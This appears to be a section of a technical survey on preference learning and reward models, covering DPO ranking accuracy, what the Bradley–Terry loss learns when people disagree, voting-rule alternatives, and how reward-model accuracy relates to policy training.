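Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a trained language model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Most of the models they tested had an accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored 53–54% with an adjustment for response length and 40–42% without it. The unadjusted scores were lower because longer responses have lower probabilities, and people usually prefer the longer response.

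DPO does not train this ordering directly, because its scores are relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the preferred response 100 times less probable than the other, and $\beta=0.1$. The DPO loss starts at 0.693. At a loss of 0.6, DPO's scores rank the pair correctly, but the preferred response is still 14 times less probable. It becomes the more probable response only when the loss drops below 0.489.

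Even perfect training may not get that far. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a 60% majority, the other response in the example is still 1.7 times as probable as the preferred one. With 70%, the preferred response becomes 48 times as probable as the other. Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate how accurate the four models would be if perfectly trained. The median accuracies over different values of $\beta$ ranged from 73% to 99%, well above what the models achieved. They found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order.

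Mohri and Zhong compute ranking error from the trained score, which for DPO measures the change from the reference model, while the 2024 figures use the probabilities themselves. The accuracies of 72–80% that they report on the two halves of their datasets therefore don't show that this problem has since become smaller. Chen and colleagues consider the probabilities more important in practice because the model generates its text from them, but they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the share of comparisons that the model's responses won, but once the model had moved far from the reference model, one tended to fall as the other rose.

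## What the Bradley–Terry loss learns when people disagree, 2023–2026

The previous section's formula for the best DPO model assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which score differences determine preference probabilities. Developers train reward models on the same assumption, since minimizing RankNet's pairwise logistic loss finds the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable under that model. Comparisons from people with different values will usually violate the assumption, but the loss still has a minimum, and the scores at that minimum still rank the responses.

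Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair and has an expected pairwise disagreement of 0.90, the lowest possible.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the share of them that $i$ wins. RankNet's gradient for a pair is the predicted probability minus the observed share. At the minimum these differences must cancel for each item, so

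$$\sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) \;=\; \sum_{j\ne i} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item $i$, and the right side is the actual number. Minimizing the loss makes these totals match for each item, but the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

If people compare every pair equally often, the observed totals in the example are 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C. Scores of 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C reproduce them:

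| Pair | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. More comparisons of the same kind will not change this.

### The Borda order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks items by Borda count if scores are unrestricted, data are unlimited and all pairs are equally common. The Borda count is a voting rule that sorts items by their average share of wins.

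A short version of the argument adds 1/2 to both sides of the equation above, as if each item had also tied with itself. With equal counts, the left side becomes

$$G(s_i) = \sum_{j} \sigma(s_i - s_j),$$

where the sum now runs over all items, including $i$. $G$ is an increasing function and it is the same function for every item. An item with more wins must therefore have a higher score. This step needs the equal counts, because with unequal ones each item has its own function and a higher total no longer implies a higher score. (If one item wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which adds the same increasing term to every item's equation.)

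Whether B's first place is a mistake depends on the target. It is a mistake for pairwise disagreement, because the order B, A, C has a disagreement of 1.00, compared with 0.90 for A, B, C. But for the Spearman correlation with people's rankings, the best order sorts items by their average number of places above the bottom. These averages are again 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C, so B should come first. With complete rankings and equal counts, the Bradley–Terry loss is therefore consistent with Spearman correlation but not with pairwise disagreement, though both are standard measures of agreement between rankings.

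### The choice of pairs

Suppose that people compare B and C only $w$ times as often as each of the other pairs. If A and B had equal scores, A's equation would give a probability of 0.60 for A over C, and so also for B over C. B's predicted wins would then be $0.5 + 0.6w$ and its observed wins $0.45 + w$, which are equal at $w = 1/8$. Below that, A comes first, even though people's opinions are the same and only the sampling has changed. Uneven sampling also produced the wrong order in the four-comparison example from 2010.

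In practice, developers often draw both responses from a language model. If the draws are independent and response $j$ makes up a share $\mu_j$ of them, $n_{ij}$ is proportional to $\mu_i\mu_j$. The factor $\mu_i$ cancels from item $i$'s equation, which leaves

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(s_i-s_j) = \sum_j \mu_j\,p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ii} = \tfrac12.$$

The left side is again one increasing function for all items, so the loss sorts by a weighted Borda count that gives common opponents more weight. In the example, B comes first exactly when C makes up more than 10% of the responses. If a language model has learned to avoid C, comparisons of its responses would reverse the order of A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with the related point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and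 changes while developers collect the data.

The set of items matters for public leaderboards too. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks users to compare the answers of two anonymous AI models and ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that a company can gain by submitting copies of one model, even when the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, because each copy gets another chance at a lucky score. That advantage disappears with unlimited data, but the effect of C on the order of A and B remains.

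### Majorities, averages and Borda counts

Instead of following pairwise majorities or the Borda order, a developer might want the response with the highest average value to users. Suppose the 55% would rate A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 out of 10, while the 45% would rate them at 0, 10 and 5. B then averages 9.45, A 5.5 and C 2.25, so B, which the loss chooses, has the highest average rating.

The loss can also fail to rank the option with the highest average value first. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. A majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, yet the loss ranks b above a because b has the highest Borda count. It beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time.

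*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from robotics, where researchers rank control programs, called policies, by how well they perform tasks. One policy scores 1 in 30% of its runs and 0 in the rest, a second scores 1 in 70% and 0 in the rest, and a third always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The third has the highest average score, 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the second and 0.30 for the first. But the second beats the third whenever it scores 1, so it wins 70% of their comparisons and the Bradley–Terry ranking puts it first.

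| Example | Highest average | Majority winner | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses A, B, C | B | A | B |
| Options a, b, c | a | a | b |
| Robot policies | third | second | second |

For the robot policies, the loss produces a ranking that matches the majority preference on every pair, so its pairwise disagreement is as low as possible. Badithela and colleagues call the loss inconsistent because they want to rank policies by average performance. Resampling the data to get confidence intervals does not help, since more data only narrows the intervals around the wrong order. Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking by the measured scores when those exist.

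Reward models usually have no such scores, and comparisons alone don't always determine the averages. Suppose half the users gain 3 from switching to a new response and half lose 1, or that half gain 1 and half lose 3. The average change is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but users split evenly in both, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the loss orders items by average value under the stronger assumption that people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every item, subject to mild conditions on its shape.

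Distributional preference learning was proposed as a way to detect disagreement by giving each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. It was tested on comparisons that judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, with no label showing which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is evidence that mixed criteria cause some of the failures, but the setting was partly artificial because GPT-3.5 relabeled half the data so that the prompt would not reveal the criterion.

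### Reasons for preferring each rule

The Borda order is a reasonable choice in the running example, where B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 45% of people. With unrestricted scores and equal counts, the Borda order also satisfies Pareto optimality, which requires that a response everyone prefers to another rank above it. This holds because, if everyone prefers B to C, B wins at least as often as C against any third response and also wins their direct comparison. The Borda order is also easy to learn, because training needs only one judgment per pair and the loss is convex.

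Supporters of majority rules can answer that A wins a direct vote against either rival, and that adding C should not change the choice between A and B. Changing how often people compare each pair does not change the majorities. Majority rules are also harder to manipulate in this case. The 55% could make A the Borda winner by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would change the totals to 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B. The 45% cannot defeat A under majority voting by misreporting their preferences, since 55% rank A first.

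However, majority preferences can form cycles, and majority rule treats 51% the same as 99%. It also doesn't protect minorities with strong needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. With only two options, the Borda count and majority rule both select the answer that omits the grants.

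### Linear rewards can overrule everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) asked whether two voting principles, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, still hold when a reward must be a linear function of fixed features, as in a reward model that trains only its last layer. Majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can produce one. The running example already violates this principle with unrestricted scores. Ge and colleagues proved that with linear rewards, a comparison loss can violate both principles even if every voter ranks every item. This is true of every loss that is convex, is non-increasing in the preferred item's lead, and can fall below its value at a tie, which includes the logistic, exponential and hinge losses.

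The construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In one version, 60% of people rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and 40% rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. A linear reward can produce either ranking, for example with feature weights (1, 3) for the first and (−1, 0) for the second. The logistic loss is lowest at weights of about (0.22, 0.09).

| Response | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.53 |
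| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.29 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but c gets the higher reward. The two are so similar that misordering them adds very little to the loss. If the first weight is positive, c′ ranks ahead only when the second weight is more than twice as large, which would fit the other 14 pairs worse. Their similarity also limits the harm here, since the two rewards differ by only 0.02. The theorem proves that such violations exist but doesn't estimate how common or harmful they are in trained reward models.

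Replacing individual votes with majority decisions before computing the loss restores majority consistency. This is similar to how Duchi and colleagues averaged preferences in 2013. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto optimality, because it treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority.

Their alternative is based on the Copeland score, the number of rivals that a response beats by majority. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills the remaining places in order in the same way. The method satisfies both principles and requires solving small linear programs, whose number grows with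 the square of the number of responses.

This method needs to know which response the majority prefers in each pair and whether the preference is unanimous, but preference datasets usually contain few judgments per person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling, or fitting a linear reward to each person and using it to rank all the responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also uses linear programming. It breaks majority cycles with the sorting method of Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, which never discards a unanimous preference, and any feasible solution of the resulting program satisfies both principles. Its method also ranks a response first if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

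### Losses for other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, instead change the loss, so that ordinary gradient descent can follow a different voting rule. One of their losses targets the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the lowest pairwise disagreement. For a comparison that the preferred item leads by $u$, it is

$$\phi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{u/\tau}}.$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, this approaches 1 for a misordered pair and 0 for a correct one. An and colleagues prove that, if ties have probability zero, the minimizers then approach the best ranking the model can represent, which is A, B, C in the running example. No convex loss can be consistent with pairwise disagreement, so this loss is not convex, and training may stop at a poor local minimum. Stopping early can also change the result. When all scores start equal, the first gradient steps move them in proportion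 to net wins, which puts B ahead, and A overtakes B only after C has fallen well behind.

Their second loss is meant to implement the Copeland rule, but the proofs do not establish that it does. One theorem shows that minimizing the loss recovers the majority preference for a single pair, and another shows that a related score counts wins correctly when the item scores are fixed. When the loss is minimized over several items together, each pair is weighted by its net preference, so the loss also approaches the Kemeny rule as smoothing and regularization vanish. In a three-way majority cycle, for instance, Copeland scores are tied, but minimizing this loss gives a ranking that goes against the weakest majority.

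An and colleagues tested both new losses on artificial preferences over five to nine items, with one free score per item. Both followed majority winners more closely than the Bradley–Terry loss did. The experiments used neither a language model nor a restricted reward model.

### The worst case for average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare alignment methods by how much average utility they can lose. They assume each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the choices depend on those utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility of the method's output.

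The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about $\beta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by training a language model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model. Training on a Bradley–Terry reward leads to higher distortion, and exponentially higher distortion when the trained model must stay close to its starting point. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently from the same distribution, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the comparisons come from the starting model itself, as is common in practice.

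Nash learning has a better worst case, but it can give a worse result for some populations. In the running example, it would always answer with A, which wins 55% of comparisons against either rival. With the ratings given earlier, A averages 5.5 out of 10, while B, the answer selected using the Bradley–Terry loss, averages 9.45.

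## Correct order or correct probabilities in reward models, 2024–2026

A developer who samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward uses only the order of the rewards. Doubling or cubing every reward would not change the choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) therefore argues that a reward model needs to match the true reward only up to an increasing transformation. The paper calls this goal order consistency and treats the Bradley–Terry likelihood as one way to reach it.

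### Order consistency

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the true rewards of two responses, and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ the learned ones. Order consistency requires

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2) > 0$$

for every pair. Since nobody observes the true reward, Sun and colleagues measure how often the model's order agrees with an annotator's choice. They assume that an annotator picks the better response with a probability $\xi(\Delta r)$ that increases with the gap $\Delta r = \lvert r_1-r_2\rvert$ and is at least 1/2. In the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3.

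The assumption allows other curves but requires a single true reward behind all the judgments. The three responses in the previous section violate it. The majorities imply the true order A, B, C, so the reward gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between B and C, yet people agree less about A and C than about B and C.

Their main proposition connects agreement with annotators to agreement with the true reward. Suppose the model matches at least a share $1-\delta\varepsilon$ of the annotations, with $\varepsilon < 0.15$, and $\xi \ge \varepsilon + \sqrt{1-3\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$ on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs. Then the model orders at least a share $1-4\varepsilon-\kappa-\delta$ of pairs correctly.

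With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0$, the model must match 99.5% of annotations and annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time, but the proposition guarantees only that the model orders 70% of pairs correctly. Counting errors directly gives a better bound. The model misorders a pair only if it disagrees with the annotator or the annotator is wrong, which happens on at most 0.5% + 2.7% = 3.2% of pairs.

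The proposition also requires more than 85% agreement. No model can predict random annotation errors, so if annotators are wrong 25% of the time, agreement cannot exceed 75% and the proposition does not apply. Order consistency is still attainable in that case, because the model's agreement with annotators equals

$$\mathbb E[\xi] - \mathbb E\big[(2\xi-1)\,\mathbf 1[\text{wrong order}]\big].$$

Agreement is therefore highest when the model correctly orders every pair on which annotators are right more than half the time. If annotators are right 75% of the time on every pair and the model agrees with them 72% of the time, the model misorders 0.03/0.5 = 6% of pairs. As with any ranking metric, though, training needs a surrogate loss.

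### Training on winners and losers

Sun and colleagues propose turning each comparison into two training examples, with the preferred response labeled "win" and the other labeled "lose". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single response, and the predicted log-odds of "win" serve as the reward. This works with any classifier, including boosted trees.

They justify the method with an upper bound on ordering errors, which holds because the classifier can misorder a pair only if it mislabels at least one of the two responses. They also prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, each response's score is at least its true reward minus a constant. Neither result shows that the classifier orders responses correctly when labels are noisy.

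With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, the score is the log-odds of a response's share of wins. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, one with a higher true reward wins at least as often against each of them, so the order is right. This share of wins is the weighted Borda count from the previous section, which also determines the order under the Bradley–Terry loss when the two responses are independent draws. The two methods then give the same ranking in the limit, even if $\xi$ is not logistic. (Single-item losses were similarly enough for the AUC.)

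The two methods can give different results when people compare some pairs of responses more often than others. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and people compare only A with B, A with D, and C with D, all equally often.

| Annotation errors | Bradley–Terry scores of A, B, C, D | Classifier scores of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in the gap | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.67, −1, 1, −1.67 |
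| About 20% on every pair | 1.39, 0, 1.39, 0 | 1.39, −1.39, 1.39, −1.39 |

In the first row, the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true rewards because its assumption holds. The classifier wrongly ranks C above B because C is compared only with the weakest response and B only with the strongest. In the second row, both methods wrongly rank C above B.

### A convergence bound for Bradley–Terry networks

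Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 AI models, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, so a reward model has to predict scores from features that responses share.

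Sun and colleagues prove a bound for networks that score an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that represents the prompt and response. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the predicted preference probabilities (a truncated version of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions) then shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

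$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the reward function, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rare near-certain preferences are. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons for a 10-dimensional embedding and about $2^{513}$ times as many for a 2,048-dimensional one. The theorem proves convergence but does not explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

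The same analysis bounds the error in reward differences, which determine both the order of responses and how much better one is than another. An error of 0.001 in the predicted probability corresponds to an error of about 0.005 in the reward difference when that difference is 1, but about 0.15 when it is 5. Comparing responses with similar rewards is therefore better for estimating reward differences accurately. For learning only the order, pairs with large gaps have an advantage because annotators make fewer mistakes on them.

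Comparing responses to different prompts is one way to get larger gaps in reward. Suppose the true rewards of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. They then choose the better response in 67.5% of random pairs. If the prompts' average rewards also have a standard deviation of 1, comparing across prompts raises this to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons within one prompt, for a broad class of reward distributions and of curves relating annotator accuracy to the reward gap.

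### Over 12,000 simulated runs

More than 12,000 experiments with simulated annotators compared the methods. The six language models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations. Each model wrote ten responses to each of about 42,000 training prompts in two Anthropic datasets, Harmless and Helpful. An existing reward model served as the true reward. The annotators chose between responses based on this reward, with random errors that were more common when the two responses' rewards were closer.

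The experiments covered six noise levels, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Sun and his co-authors trained a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier using the same kind of network, and a boosted-tree classifier. They measured how much the true reward rose when each model picked the best of 500 responses to a test prompt.

| Condition | Better method |
|---|---|
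| Fewer than 10% wrong labels | Bradley–Terry |
| Higher error rates | classifiers, which also lost less as errors increased |
| 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons at the default noise level | classifiers |
| Random pairs of responses | comparing across prompts |
| Two middle-ranked responses out of ten | comparing across prompts; same-prompt pairs often gave no useful reward model |
| Best and worst responses out of ten | little need to compare across prompts |

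The paper plots these gains but does not give their numerical values. Random pairs from the same prompt had an average reward gap similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that the lack of contrast is common in practice.

The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so these experiments do not test what happens when people have different values. For random same-prompt pairs, both losses have the same best order in the limit, so the classifiers' advantage under noise must come from finite data, restricted models or the optimization. The simulated annotators scored all answers on a single scale, but people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof, so the cross-prompt results may be weaker with human annotators.

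### When the size of a reward gap matters

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ selection. An almost perfect one can still fail badly. For example, a model that orders 499 of 500 responses correctly but puts the worst one first has a pairwise accuracy of 99.6%, yet it picks the worst response.

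Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the rewards. It usually maximizes the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy (the trained language model) is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and two responses that are equally likely at the start, a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it 0.95. Multiplying every reward by 3 has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by 3, so developers can correct the overall scale by tuning $\lambda$.

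Tuning $\lambda$ cannot correct reward gaps that are wrong relative to each other. Suppose the better response is worth 1 more than the worse one for one prompt and 3 more for a second prompt, but the reward model swaps the two gaps. The model still orders both pairs correctly. If the worse responses are worth 0, however, the policy's average true reward drops from 1.79 to 1.57, because training shifts the policy further toward the better response on the prompt where that response is worth only 1.

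Averages across prompts depend on scale as well. If one language model scores 2 on each of two prompts and another scores 0 and 3, the first has the higher average. Replacing each score $s$ with $e^s$ preserves the order of all the scores but gives the second model the higher average, 10.5 to 7.4.

| Use of the reward model | What must be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of $n$ responses | the order, above all at the top |
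| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | reward differences within each prompt, on one scale across prompts |
| Comparing language models by average reward | reward differences, on one scale across prompts |
| Rejecting responses below a fixed quality | the absolute level of the reward |
| Predicting how many people prefer a response | the preference probabilities |

A separate constant for each prompt cancels out in the first three uses, provided the language models in the third use all answer the same prompts. The constant does matter for the fourth use, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine it.

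### Reward variance and the speed of training

Training may take too long to reach the final policy, even when that policy would be good. Razin and colleagues trace this to reward variance, the variance of the rewards the reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two such responses.

To see why it matters, consider a policy with a separate adjustable logit for each response to one prompt, and ignore the KL penalty. Policy gradient, the usual training method, changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

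$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]\big).$$

For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of $g$, the difference between their logits grows at a rate of $g/2$. Training is therefore initially 30 times slower with a gap of 0.1 than with a gap of 3, although the responses are ranked correctly in both cases.

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. When the policy has a separate logit for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast, for example because the inaccurate model gives a high reward to a single good response.

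In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They tested five learned reward models that differed in the share of training pairs sampled from the policy, and a perfectly accurate one made by shrinking the gaps in the true reward. All the rewards were normalized to the same scale. The table shows four of the reward functions.

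| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first two epochs (passes through the prompts), one learned model beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy exploited errors in those rewards.

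Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. Six models are too few for precise estimates, and one was built to be accurate but slow, so the experiment is better evidence that accuracy is insufficient than that high accuracy does harm.

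### Pairwise accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on human-labeled comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that researchers had paid little attention to how this accuracy relates to the performance of a policy trained with the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) presents a benchmark for reward models and compares its scores with the results of reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Policies performed significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. In these cases, some of the top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

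A reward model's accuracy can also change during training as the policy's responses change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial two-dimensional problem. The reward model was accurate on the starting policy's outputs but soon became less accurate as the policy moved away from them, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on the region around the current policy's outputs brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

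Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some ranking errors speed up training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. By the formula above, the mediocre response's logit at first grows 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and training stalls.

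If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy moves directly toward the best response. In the simplified setting, this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. When the two responses have similar features, a mediocre reward may do no harm.

They used this theory to modify the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a ranking error if the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward, because training then moves the policy away from those responses. In tests with 13 reward models and four small language models, the modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy tested, and was negative in some settings.

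Changing the scale of the rewards can also help. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss to keep the rewards in each batch centered on zero and limit extreme values. With unrestricted scores, the penalty would not change any reward difference, since the pairwise loss ignores constant shifts. The paper still reports an accuracy gain of over 5% on complex tasks in one benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the policy's responses were 40% shorter and did 7% better on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison test.

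### Distributions over ratings

A single score cannot express both how good a response is and how uncertain that judgment is. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses, the probability that the chosen one wins is

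$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t),$$

and training minimizes $-\log P(\text{win})$. Suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response then has the higher rating with probability 0.63, and the two tie with probability 0.26. The loss counts ties as failures. With continuous ratings, the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which all responses have Gumbel distributions of the same shape and differ only in location.

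Unlike single scores, rating distributions can represent majority cycles, as in the earlier example of items A, B and C with random grades. The developer still has to reduce each distribution to a number to choose a response. In that example, sorting by average rating puts B first, although A usually beats B.

Comparisons alone also do not determine what a rating of 2 means. The method's optional training step therefore uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to move each response's distribution into the matching part of the scale. These labels supply the absolute level that a quality threshold needs.

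On three benchmarks, the version with 32 billion parameters averaged 68.5% accuracy, or 68.9% with the quality labels. A Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters reached 64.3%. The two models differ in their underlying language model as well as their loss, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of using distributions. It also measures only whether each model orders pairs correctly, not whether its probabilities are accurate.
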